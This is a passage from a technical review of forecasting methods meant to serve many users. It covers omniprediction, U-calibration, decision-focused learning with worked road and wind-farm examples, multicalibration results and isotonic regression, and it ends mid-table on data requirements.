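The game produces a randomized model, so two patients with identical records could get different reports. Calculating the full range of possible reports for one patient requires solving a separate problem for every training case. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) left open whether a predictor that doesn't randomize could have equally low error, and Gibbs and Tibshirani show that one can for bounded proper losses.

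The method merges the benchmark predictors directly. With two thresholds, each benchmark only classifies a case as above or below its own threshold. If both classify it as above, the merged prediction is above both thresholds, and if both classify it as below, the prediction is below both. If the case is classified as above the lower threshold and below the higher one, the prediction falls between them. The benchmarks contradict each other only when one puts a case below the lower threshold and the other puts it above the higher one. The developer then checks how often the outcome occurred in all such training cases and sets the prediction accordingly.

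In the three-point example, the contradiction arises only at x = 0.05. It rains in 30% of those cases, so the merged report is below 0.35. The report is above 0.75 for x = 0.45 and between the two thresholds for x = 0.85. All three reports are on the correct side of both thresholds, which no straight line could achieve.

With m thresholds, there are 2^m combinations of answers, and most would have too few training cases to estimate a frequency. The method therefore merges neighboring thresholds in pairs, then merges the results until one predictor is left. Each merge starts with the predictor for the higher thresholds. It then goes through the thresholds on both sides, checks the cases where the two predictors disagree, and switches to the other predictor when the data favor it. The proof uses fresh data for each round of merging, but Gibbs and Tibshirani reused the same data in their experiments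 without trouble.

### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues study a similar goal for forecasts made one day at a time, with nothing to go on but past outcomes. Let β be the fraction of wet days over the whole period. The U-calibration error of forecasts p₁, …, p_T is

$$\max_{\ell}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(p_t,y_t)-\ell(\beta,y_t)\big],$$

where ℓ ranges over all proper scoring rules with values between −1 and 1. The base rate β is the best constant forecast under every proper score, so this is omniprediction with constant forecasts as the benchmark class.

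The earlier example of a forecaster who always reports 0 or 1 showed that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee that this error is low. Kleinberg and colleagues use the same kind of forecaster to prove the same for any bounded proper score that depends on the forecast. Suppose half of all days are wet. A 0-or-1 forecaster does better than a constant forecast of 50% if always right and worse if always wrong, so the two tie at some error rate in between (a quarter, for the Brier score). Under some other score, the constant forecast then does better, and the 0-or-1 forecaster's regret grows with the number of days. The proof doesn't cover log loss, which is unbounded.

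U-calibration is defined over infinitely many scores, but a developer can estimate the error by checking only the V-shaped ones. A score is V-shaped if its expected penalty under truthful reports, when plotted, forms an upside-down V with its point at some threshold v. Such a score equals 2L_v plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast, so it represents a user with two actions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score is a sum of V-shaped scores with a total weight of at most 2, plus a part that has no effect on regret. The U-calibration error is therefore between one and two times the largest regret under a V-shaped score.

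The factor of two also applies to omnipredictors. Gibbs and Tibshirani equate the error over all proper losses between 0 and 1 with the largest error under any L_c, but those proper losses include the ordinary error rate, which equals 2L_0.5.

The regret of each two-action user is easy to calculate. A user whose threshold c is below the base rate would protect every day if they relied on that rate. Following the forecasts instead leaves them unprotected whenever the report is c or lower, so their average regret is

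$$(1-c)\times(\text{share of days that are wet with a report} \le c)\;-\;c\times(\text{share that are dry with a report} \le c).$$

A similar formula counts false alarms for users with higher thresholds.

Kleinberg and colleagues also give a forecasting algorithm that keeps U-calibration error low for any sequence of weather. It reports the fraction of past days that were wet, plus random noise chosen so that each user choosing between two actions behaves as if they were running a good learning algorithm. A guarantee for every sequence requires the noise because, if the forecasts were predictable, the weather could be dry whenever the report was 0.5 or more and wet whenever it was less. The merging method doesn't need noise because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

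### Amounts, quantiles and groups

For a yes/no outcome, a single probability specifies the whole distribution. An amount, such as tomorrow's sales, is harder to summarize because shops with different costs need different quantiles. Reporting the whole distribution would serve every user but could take many numbers, so *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) looks for shorter descriptions that suffice for a whole family of losses.

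A developer can also commit to one functional. Gibbs and Tibshirani note that their algorithms carry over to the mean or a single quantile, because the consistent scores for these are also averages over simple threshold losses. The model then competes under all suitably regular scores for that functional, but it doesn't help a user who needs a different functional.

*Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to a set of quantiles. Its basic user might be a hospital that can either pay C for extra capacity or risk losing L if admissions exceed its current capacity. The hospital should expand when the (1 − C/L)-quantile of admissions is above that capacity. The algorithm keeps a weight for every combination of capacity, quantile level and benchmark forecaster. It chooses all the quantiles together because separate games could put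 the 0.8-quantile above the 0.9-quantile, and sorting them afterwards can increase users' losses. The guarantee covers bounded losses that depend only on the chosen quantiles, which excludes log loss.

Outcomes with several categories are harder to handle. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more categories, no family of scores with a fixed number of parameters can generate all proper scores. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) gives a method for many categories, but Kim and colleagues point out that its guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of categories grows. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) adds the requirement that the model work through a set of linear scores.

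Users may also care about different populations. An intensive-care doctor and an actuary could use the same risk model for different patients, and a model that competes well on average might do badly for either group. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) requires the omniprediction guarantee to hold within every group in a stated collection, even if the groups overlap. The tolerance is ε/√P for a group that makes up a fraction P of the population. A group containing 1% of patients therefore has ten times the whole population's tolerance, which reflects how little data there is about it.

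Balakrishnan and colleagues use step calibration. It requires the model's errors to cancel out within each group over the cases where the model's report is at most v and a benchmark's report is at most w, for every v, w and benchmark. This is easier than full calibration because errors at neighboring reports can offset each other. They prove that step calibration is enough to compete with the benchmarks in every group, under every loss function that doesn't fluctuate too much as the action changes.

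### What is it worth to match the benchmark?

An omnipredictor's guarantee means little if its benchmark class is weak. An example from Kleinberg and colleagues illustrates this, although they use it to show that U-calibration doesn't require calibration. The first half of a period is wet, the second half is dry, and each day's forecast is the fraction of days so far that were wet. Over a long period, this does exactly as well as the base rate for every user, so its average U-calibration error is zero. But the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% on every dry day, and the expected calibration error is about 0.35. Someone who assumed that each day would be like the one before would have been wrong only once.

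An omnipredictor can do much better than this guarantee, however. In the three-point example, the omnipredictor with two reports beat the best line for the user with a threshold of 0.75. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give cases where a multicalibrated predictor makes markedly fewer errors than any linear combination of the benchmark functions. They also prove that for convex losses, multicalibration for a set of simple functions is enough for a predictor to compete with linear combinations of a limited number of them, which is a stronger benchmark than the individual functions.

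A developer can also choose a demanding benchmark. Kim and colleagues used the forecasts of 18 research groups that predicted COVID-19 hospitalizations. A hospital would benefit from a model that does as well as whichever group's forecasts are best for it, even if none of the groups was close to the truth. Another sensible choice is to include the rules that users already follow, such as a clinic's current protocol. The guarantee then ensures that switching to the model won't make the clinic much worse off on average. Neither choice helps if none of the benchmarks uses an important input, because the model can then satisfy the guarantee without using it either.

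For users with low thresholds, the tolerance matters as much as the benchmark. Someone who can protect themselves for 0.01 a day never has to lose more than that, but a tolerance of 0.01 would let the model double their loss. Thresholds this low are common for severe weather, so a developer with such users needs a much smaller tolerance or has to give their losses more weight.

It is also unclear how much of this works outside theory. In 2024, a writer signing as Jessica on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University observed that multicalibration and omniprediction had far fewer empirical results than other ways of expressing uncertainty. She doubted that developers would have enough data when there are many inputs or many possible outcomes, as in some medical diagnosis, and was unconvinced by theorists who told her that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could "just use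 a multicalibrated model". The COVID-19 forecasts are a more realistic test than most, but they competed with only 18 benchmarks, whereas a class of linear predictors contains infinitely many.

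## Find out the stakes and train on the decision itself

Some developers can find out what their users stand to lose. A delivery company that builds its own traffic model knows what an hour of driving costs, and a wind farm's contract sets the penalty for supplying too little power. Decision-focused learning uses this information during training to score a model on the losses that result from acting on its predictions. Its supporters argue that a limited model has to be wrong somewhere, and that its errors do the least harm where they don't change any decisions.

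### A choice between two roads

The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates the argument with two routes, one of which always takes the same time. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) tests training methods on a choice of this kind. With the paper's costs converted into minutes, the main road always takes 20 minutes. The side road takes 40x minutes, where x is the amount of traffic, up to x = 0.55, and 22 minutes in heavier traffic. Traffic is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A driver should therefore take the side road only when x is below 0.5.

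Suppose the developer can fit only a straight line to the side road's times. The line with the lowest squared error is 11.6 + 7.4x, which has a root-mean-square error of 4.1 minutes. The line 18.3 + 3.4x is less accurate, with an error of 5.4 minutes.

| Traffic, x | Actual time on side road | More accurate line | Less accurate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 13.1 (take side road) | 19.0 (take side road) |
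| 0.8 | 22 | 17.5 (take side road) | 21.0 (take main road) |
| 1.6 | 22 | 23.4 (take main road) | 23.7 (take main road) |

The more accurate line stays below 20 until x reaches 1.14, so a driver who follows it takes the side road too often and averages 18.1 minutes. The less accurate line crosses 20 at the right place. A driver who follows it always chooses correctly and averages 17.5 minutes.

Knowing the stakes can also reduce how much data the developer needs to collect. As Liu explains, once the plausible range for the side road's average time at some level of traffic is entirely above or entirely below 20 minutes, timing more journeys at that level can't change the driver's choice. The developer should time journeys near x = 0.5 instead.

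### How the training works

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Predict the unknown quantities for a past case, such as the travel times on a particular day.
2. Solve the user's problem as if the predictions were true, for example by finding the fastest route.
3. Calculate what that decision would actually have cost, and subtract the cost of the best decision in hindsight.
4. Adjust the model in the direction that reduces this loss.

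The loss in step 3 comes from *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017). The last step is difficult because gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and this loss is flat almost everywhere. A small change in a predicted time usually leaves the route unchanged, so the loss stays the same until the route switches, and then it jumps.

Developers usually get around this with a surrogate, a smoother loss that stands in for the real one. Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ is never lower than the real loss, and for simple models its only local minima are global ones. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and Wilder, 2022) shows how to train a surrogate automatically instead of designing one by hand for each task. The trained surrogates did better than hand-designed ones on three resource allocation problems.

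Gupta and Huang build a surrogate from the user's own optimisation problem. Let d be the predicted extra time on the side road compared with the main road, and D the actual extra time. The driver takes the side road if d is negative, so the extra time they expect is V(d) = min(d, 0). For a small positive number h, the surrogate is

$$\frac{V(d)-V(d-hD)}{h}.$$

Suppose the side road is actually 2 minutes slower, so D = 2. The driver's real loss is 2 if d is negative and 0 if it is positive. With h = 1, the surrogate is also 2 for negative d, but it falls gradually to 0 as d rises from 0 to 2, so it has a slope near the switch. A smaller h makes the surrogate steeper and closer to the real loss, and the developer can reduce h as the data grow. Gupta and Huang prove that minimising this surrogate eventually leads to the best decisions any model in the family can produce, even if the family doesn't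 contain the true model. However, the surrogate can have many local minima, and finding its global minimum can be intractable in the worst case.

Sometimes nobody can write down the user's loss. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (2024) covers the case where the developer sees only how well each past action turned out. Its method still trains for low regret, but it needs data from randomly chosen actions, which few users would allow for high-stakes decisions.

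### When it beats ordinary training

Decision-focused learning helps most when the model is misspecified, meaning that none of the predictors it could learn is the true one. In the road example, a driver who always chooses correctly saves about 1.5 minutes a journey compared with always taking the side road. A driver who relies on the least-squares line loses 42% of that saving, however much data the developer has. When Gupta and Huang removed the bend, so that a straight line could fit perfectly, every method they tried, including least squares, lost less than 0.6%. They used only 20 training cases, plus 200 more to choose the final version of each model.

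The choice of surrogate also matters. With the bend, SPO+ did almost as badly as least squares, while Gupta and Huang's surrogate did much better. Their surrogate also did better at choosing investments from real returns on 12 US industry portfolios, though every method fell far short of the best possible choices. On a standard route-finding benchmark with random costs, it only matched the existing surrogates.

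Theory supports the same division. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) that training on the decision reduces the two largest components of regret when the model is misspecified, but that ordinary training can do better when the model is nearly right. If the side road's time really follows a straight line, journeys in heavy traffic help show where the line crosses 20 minutes. Training on squared error uses this information, but the decision loss depends only on which road the driver would take.

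*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds a third method, which fits no model and picks the decision that would have had the lowest loss on past data. When misspecification is severe compared with the noise in the data, this method does best, followed by decision-focused training and then ordinary training. But it produces only a decision for one user, not a forecast that others could use.

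### When the user's losses differ from those in training

Suppose a second driver uses the same traffic model, but their main road takes only 15 minutes. They should take the side road when x is below 0.375. With the least-squares line, they take it when x is below 0.46 and lose less than 0.1 minutes a journey on average. The other line never predicts less than 18.3 minutes, so they never take the side road and lose 1.4 minutes, more than twice what the first driver gains from the same line.

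The developer can't detect this from the decision loss. The loss is the same for 18.3 + 3.4x and 10 + 20x because both cross 20 at x = 0.5, but the second predicts 50 minutes in the heaviest traffic. If the model predicts times for both roads, doubling every prediction leaves the loss unchanged, as Liu points out for a broad class of problems. The doubled predictions would badly mislead someone comparing the drive with a 30-minute train journey. *DFF* (2025) describes such shifts as a known problem, because the predictions lose their physical meaning.

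Direct experimental evidence is scarce because researchers usually test a model on the decision they trained it for. The breast cancer model trained with a 2% threshold is a warning, because its reported risks were far from the true ones.

Retraining can help if the losses change slowly. Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Decision-Focused Learning* that earlier work assumed a fixed objective, and they give algorithms with regret guarantees for one that changes over time. A road authority could use this approach when the price of salt rises, but it would not help two authorities that face different prices on the same night.

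### Training for a range of users

A developer who knows roughly who the users are can average the decision loss over them. Suppose drivers' main roads take from 0 to 30 minutes, with all times equally common. As with the Brier score, weighting all users equally gives squared error. If the side road takes g minutes on average and the model predicts t, the drivers' average regret is (t − g)²/60. The least-squares line now does better, with an average regret of 0.28 minutes against 0.49 for the line that suited the first driver. So decision-focused training for a wide enough range of users becomes ordinary training. With a narrower range, such as 18 to 22 minutes, it becomes training on a score restricted to plausible thresholds.

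In *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, Tang and Khalil (2022) trained one model for several known tasks, which were delivery rounds and shortest paths on the same simulated road network. The model was too simple to capture the true travel costs. With 100 training cases, ordinary training predicted the costs more accurately but led to much worse routes. A model trained on the combined decision losses, weighted to keep any one task from dominating, generally did better than separate models for each task. With 1,000 cases, that advantage disappeared. They tested the model on the tasks it was trained for, so the results don't show how well it would work for someone with a new task.

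### Mixing decision loss with prediction loss

Another compromise is to train on the decision loss and an ordinary prediction loss together. Tang and Khalil found that adding squared error consistently improved the decisions themselves, probably because squared error still has a gradient where the decision loss is flat.

The balance between the two can be hard to set. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients while training a model to choose websites for advertisements. The prediction loss often pulled the model in a direction that made decisions worse, and its gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than the decision loss's. Adding the losses could therefore leave the decision loss with little influence. They instead move the model in the direction halfway between the two gradients, whatever their sizes. In a second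 version, the influence of the prediction loss gradually fades as training goes on. The table gives regret for the first version on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Problem | Prediction loss only | Decision loss only | Equal mix of losses | Halfway direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing items of equal weight | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Advertising | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.102 |
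| Advertising, harder version | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.533 | 0.278 |
| Investment portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.504 |

Each figure averages only ten runs, and many of the differences are uncertain. The portfolio differences are about the same size as the reported standard errors. The clearest gain is on the harder advertising problem, where training with the halfway direction gave half the regret of training on prediction loss alone.

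Mixing doesn't remove the conflict between users of a misspecified model. In the road example, 18.3 + 3.4x is the most accurate of the lines that serve the first driver perfectly. Adding a very small amount of squared error to the decision loss would select that line, and the second driver would still lose 1.4 minutes. Adding more would help the second driver but hurt the first.

Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, apply the idea to models that produce ensembles. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-DFL*, had already trained generative models for decisions, with a focus on worst-case outcomes. Raeth and Ludwig's aim is to keep a full probability forecast that other calculations can use. For a single quantity such as wind speed, their training loss is

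$$(1-w)\times\text{CRPS}+w\times\text{decision loss}.$$

Including the CRPS makes the total loss strictly proper for any w below 1. In a simulated test, a model trained on the decision loss alone still led to good actions, but its forecasts no longer resembled the true distribution.

Their main test concerns an offshore wind farm in the Norwegian North Sea, whose operator must promise a fraction a of full power six hours ahead. The operator earns a and pays λ times the square of any shortfall. The worst shortfalls come in very high winds, when the turbines shut down for safety. With λ = 5 and w = 0.9, the decision loss in high winds fell by 11% for one type of model, and the CRPS there improved by 12%. Such winds are rare, however, and the average decision loss over all conditions barely changed. Forecasts also became slightly worse for winds in which the turbines run at full power. A second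 type of model, already well calibrated in high winds, improved consistently there only with λ = 10.

In a test on frost protection in Berlin, the mixed loss left users' average costs almost unchanged and made the CRPS worse, but it made the model's estimates of those costs up to about 15% more accurate. Frost occurred in about a quarter of cases, so a model trained on the CRPS alone had probably already learned enough about temperatures near freezing.

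The wind farm's costs also show how training for one user can neglect another. Suppose the turbines will shut down with probability q and otherwise run at full power. The expected loss from promising a fraction a of full power is −a + λqa², so the best promise is 1/(2λq), or full power if that is lower. An operator with λ = 5 should promise full power whenever q is at most 10%. An operator with λ = 10 should promise full power only when q is at most 5%, and half of full power when q is 10%.

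The decision loss has no slope where small changes in the forecast leave the best promise at full power. When the model is trained for the first operator, only the CRPS therefore trains it to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk, and with w = 0.9 the CRPS has a tenth of its usual weight. If the model reports 5% when the risk is 10%, the first operator loses nothing, but the second promises full power and earns nothing on average after penalties, instead of a quarter of the revenue from full power.

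Raeth and Ludwig acknowledge that their method needs a separate model for each decision-maker, with w tuned to the task. A wind farm may be able to do that, but a weather service can't train a model for each of its millions of users.

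## Does ordinary training already serve every user?

Calibration repairs and omnipredictors require extra data and effort. A developer could skip them if ordinary training on log loss already produced a calibrated model, both overall and within groups. Many practitioners assume it at least produces calibration. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, describes logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it directly optimizes log loss.

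*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half the cases are positive, with an input x spread evenly from −1 to 3, and half are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1. The outcome is therefore certain when x is below −1 or above 1, and equally likely to be positive or negative in between. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve. Even with unlimited data, the curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of 70% at x = 0.59, where the true chance is 50%, and 81% at x = 1, above which every case is positive.

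### Calibration from a score that is hard to improve

The S-shaped curve would have a lower log loss if every report between 19% and 81% moved toward 50% and the rest moved toward 0% or 100%. Logistic regression can't make this change, but a more flexible model could. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its reports would lower its loss by much.

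A remapping is gentle if the amount it adds to a report p, written η(p), never changes faster than p does (a Lipschitz condition). The smooth calibration error uses the same kind of function, with values between −1 and 1:

$$\text{smCE}=\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}[(y-p(x))\,\eta(p(x))].$$

Without the limit on how fast η can change, this maximum would be the expected calibration error. The limit matters when reports are close together. Suppose half of all days are wet, and a model reports 0.49 on the wet days and 0.51 on the dry ones. Its expected calibration error is 0.51, but its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because moving each report by 0.01, to 0.50, would make the model perfectly calibrated.

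Let G be the most that a gentle remapping could take off the Brier score. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

$$\text{smCE}^2\le G\le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

The proof uses the same calculation as the earlier multiaccuracy repairs. Adding βη(p) to each report changes the expected Brier score by

$$-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,\eta(p)]+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(p)^2].$$

With the η that attains the maximum above and β equal to smCE, the score falls by at least smCE². So if no gentle remapping could improve a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Any gentle remapping, with β set to 1, lowers the score by at most 2 smCE, because the first term can't reduce it by more than that and the second never reduces it. A similar result holds for log loss, with the remapping applied to the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

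A neural network can carry out a gentle remapping with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained network to be calibrated, since otherwise its developers would have missed an easy improvement. They prove this for training that finds the best trade-off between the score and the network's complexity, but for ordinary gradient descent it is only a plausible conjecture. The argument also concerns the score on new cases, so a good score on the training data isn't enough. Image classifiers from around 2017 fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were poorly calibrated. Newer models, trained on far more data, tend to be better calibrated.

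Some users can still lose by relying on a model whose smooth calibration error is tiny. In the example with reports of 0.49 and 0.51, a user with a threshold of 0.5 protects on the dry days and not on the wet ones. They lose 0.75 a day on average, compared with 0.5 if they relied on the base rate. Rounding the reports at random, as Bairaktari and colleagues recommend, would remove most of this regret.

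### Multicalibration from large networks

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument from calibration to multicalibration. Suppose a small network with k nodes can compute a weighting of cases under which a model's average weighted error is larger than γ in absolute value. By the same calculation, adding a multiple of that weighting to the model's predictions would lower the Brier score by more than γ². The corrected model is also a neural network, with k + 2 more nodes.

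The best Brier score that networks of a given size can achieve is between 0 and 1 and never rises as the size increases. Adding k + 2 nodes can therefore lower it by more than α at no more than (k+2)/α sizes. At every other size, a network whose score is within ε of the best for that size is multicalibrated, with an error of at most √(α+ε), for all groups and weightings that a k-node network can identify.

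With k = 98, ε = 0 and a permitted error of 0.1, there are at most 10,000 exceptional sizes. These could include every size below 10,000 nodes, but a developer who picked a size at random from the first ten million would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking an exceptional one. Adding a small penalty for size to the training loss avoids the exceptions altogether.

This is surprising because training on just one loss produces a multicalibrated model, which is an omnipredictor for many losses. The Brier-trained line in the earlier three-point example failed because no straight line could make the correction it needed. But the theorem assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size for the whole population. It doesn't establish that gradient descent does so, or how many cases that would take, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training neural networks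 automatically makes them fair.

### Experiments with and without repair

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how much repair adds in practice. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, such as people over 60 or comments that mention a religion. They took any data needed for repair out of the training data. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times with different settings and measured calibration error in the worst-affected group, smoothing over nearby predictions.

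The table gives their results for MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. The algorithm from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues fixes one violation at a time, and the one from Haghtalab and colleagues is based on a game. Isotonic regression, the order-preserving repair mentioned earlier, does not use group membership.

| Model | No repair | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson | Haghtalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
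| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

No repair significantly helped the first three models, which were already fairly well calibrated overall. The other three improved a lot, but the Hébert-Johnson column is suspicious because its figures are the same for all six models, as is the accuracy of 83.5%. The best setting probably used all the data for the repair and left none to train the original model. If so, the algorithm replaced these models instead of repairing them. The unrepaired neural network had a higher accuracy, 86.4%.

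The decision tree results also show that a theoretical guarantee that assumes unlimited data may not hold in practice. A tree can give each of its leaves any probability, so with unlimited data, training on a proper score should leave it calibrated. Logistic regression has no such guarantee, yet it did much better here, probably because the trees overfitted.

On three of the other tabular datasets, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated. On HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, the reductions were 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network's worst-group error on HMDA was lowest when 40% of the training data was used for multicalibration, but accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

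Repair helped more with images and text. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six tests. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that looks for cancer in tissue images, and from 0.094 to 0.047 for one that classifies product reviews. In a test on toxic comments, the algorithm lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. The largest models in the study had about 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

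Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, found that models needed more correction. Their method corrects a finished model by training many small decision trees to minimize ordinary squared error. Each tree can split the cases only twice, by the model's prediction or by group membership. The table shows the results on new cases, with outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

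| Task | Squared error before | Squared error after | Worst-group calibration error before | Worst-group calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion type | 0.226 | 0.148 | 0.291 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.282 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Age from a photograph | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| Income | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.044 |
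| Travel time to work | 0.0302 | 0.0298 | 0.072 | 0.032 |

Jin and colleagues identify travel time as the task where the original model needed little repair. They prove that if a model's multicalibration error is above α, some correction can cut its squared error by more than α². The trees cut squared error by 0.0004 on travel time, so if they found nearly the best correction, the original multicalibration error was at most about 0.02. However, this measure gives small groups little weight, and the worst group still improved noticeably.

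The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hansen and colleagues found almost nothing to gain on a similar income task, but their models were already well calibrated. Jin and colleagues started with a linear model whose squared error fell by more than a fifth after the repair. Some of that gain may have come from the information about groups and the extra data, but the original training had clearly missed easy improvements. A developer can check their own model the same way, by training a small correction and measuring how much it lowers the score on new cases.

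In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (September 2026) examine whether multicalibration justifies holding back training data. They analyze a method close to ordinary training that Tax and colleagues had already tested in practice. In each round, a learner receives the usual inputs plus the previous round's prediction, and minimizes squared error. Training stops when a round reduces the error by less than a set amount.

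The guarantee depends on which corrections the learner can express. If it can add any multiple of each benchmark function to the reports, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also apply different corrections to different ranges of reports, the result is multicalibrated once the developer rounds the final reports. For example, suppose there are 20 ranges and the benchmark functions lie between −1 and 1. Stopping when no correction would lower the squared error by more than 0.0025 then limits the multicalibration error to 0.1. This takes at most 400 rounds if each round finds the best correction. The method doesn't necessarily need less data than earlier ones, because a learner that can express more corrections is harder to train.

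### Isotonic regression on six cases

Isotonic regression is the cheapest of these repairs to try, since it has no settings to tune. It usually relies on an algorithm called pool adjacent violators:

1. Sort the cases by the model's report, and start with each outcome as its own group.
2. Find two neighboring groups where the lower reports have an average outcome at least as high as the higher reports do.
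3. Merge them and take the average outcome of the merged group.
4. Repeat until the averages rise from each group to the next, then replace every report with its group's average.

Here is the algorithm applied to six days of rain forecasts:

| Model's report | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After first merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
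| After second merge | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

A final merge joins the last two days, whose value stays at 1. The average Brier score falls from 0.187 to 0.111. A user with a threshold of 0.5 no longer protects on the 0.6 day, and their total loss from mistakes falls from 1 to 0.5. A user with a threshold of 0.25 still protects on all three middle days. They lose 0.5 to false alarms, but not protecting would lose them 0.75 to the missed rain. No other remapping that keeps the order would give either user a lower loss on these six days.

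The guarantee from Gopalan and colleagues, that one remapping serves every proper score, is exact on the cases used to fit it. This follows from the merging step. Suppose the lower of two neighboring groups has the higher average outcome. An order-preserving remapping can't give the lower group a higher report, so if the two reports differ, they differ in the wrong direction. They can be made equal by moving one or both toward their groups' averages, which never worsens the expected score under a proper score. So merging the groups is safe whatever the user's loss function is. After the last merge, each group's average is the best possible report for it under every proper score.

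Six cases are far too few to trust reports of 0 and 1 on new days. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for bounded scores, the guarantee holds on new cases with an error of at most ε, and the number of past cases needed grows only slightly faster than 1/ε². But isotonic regression can't separate cases that have the same report. If a model reports 0.3 for two equally large groups of patients whose true risks are 0.1 and 0.5, isotonic regression leaves the report unchanged because 0.3 is the correct average.

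### What would settle it for large models

The closest evidence on large models comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran over 650 tests on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They then checked how often the most common answer was right.

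Nearly all models trained only to predict text, by minimizing log loss, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the same argument about easy improvements. A model can correct its overconfidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. When the models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they often couldn't predict this, and their calibration was poor. On grade-school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but many samples disagreed with it. Many models trained further to follow instructions were also miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

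These tests cover calibration over whole sets of questions, not within groups or for particular users. A decisive experiment would give each method the same total amount of data. One version of a model would use all of it for ordinary training, and others would hold some back for isotonic regression, a multicalibration algorithm or Jin and colleagues' trees. It should include models of several sizes, both before and after the further training that companies give them, and models that reason before answering.

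The researchers would choose the groups in advance, then measure users' losses on new cases at many thresholds within each group. If losses range from 0 to 1, testing 10,000 cases per group would keep the standard error of each average below about 0.005. If no repair reduced losses by more than chance could explain, ordinary training would be enough for those users. If isotonic regression did as well as the other repairs, developers could use it alone. Multicalibration would be worth using only if it helped groups that isotonic regression could not.

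## What serving every user costs in data and computation

For yes/no outcomes, training one model to serve every user often doesn't take far more data than training a model for one user. However, some methods need much more data or computation than others, and one version of the goal is impossible.

Theorists study two settings. With fixed data, the developer trains on n past cases from the same distribution as future ones. In sequential forecasting, the model makes T forecasts and receives each outcome before making the next forecast, and its guarantee must hold for any sequence of outcomes.

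The table compares guarantees for yes/no outcomes. It omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes a very simple benchmark class, so it is useful for comparing rows but not for deciding how much data to collect. The sections below explain the rates and the term "mixable".

| Setting | Guarantee | Average error | Data needed to halve the error | Cases for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
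| Fixed data | Lowest loss for one user | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 10,000 |
| Fixed data | Omniprediction, all bounded proper losses | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 10,000 |
| Fixed data | Calibration and multiaccuracy | n^(−2/5) at best | at least 5.7 times | at least 100,000 |
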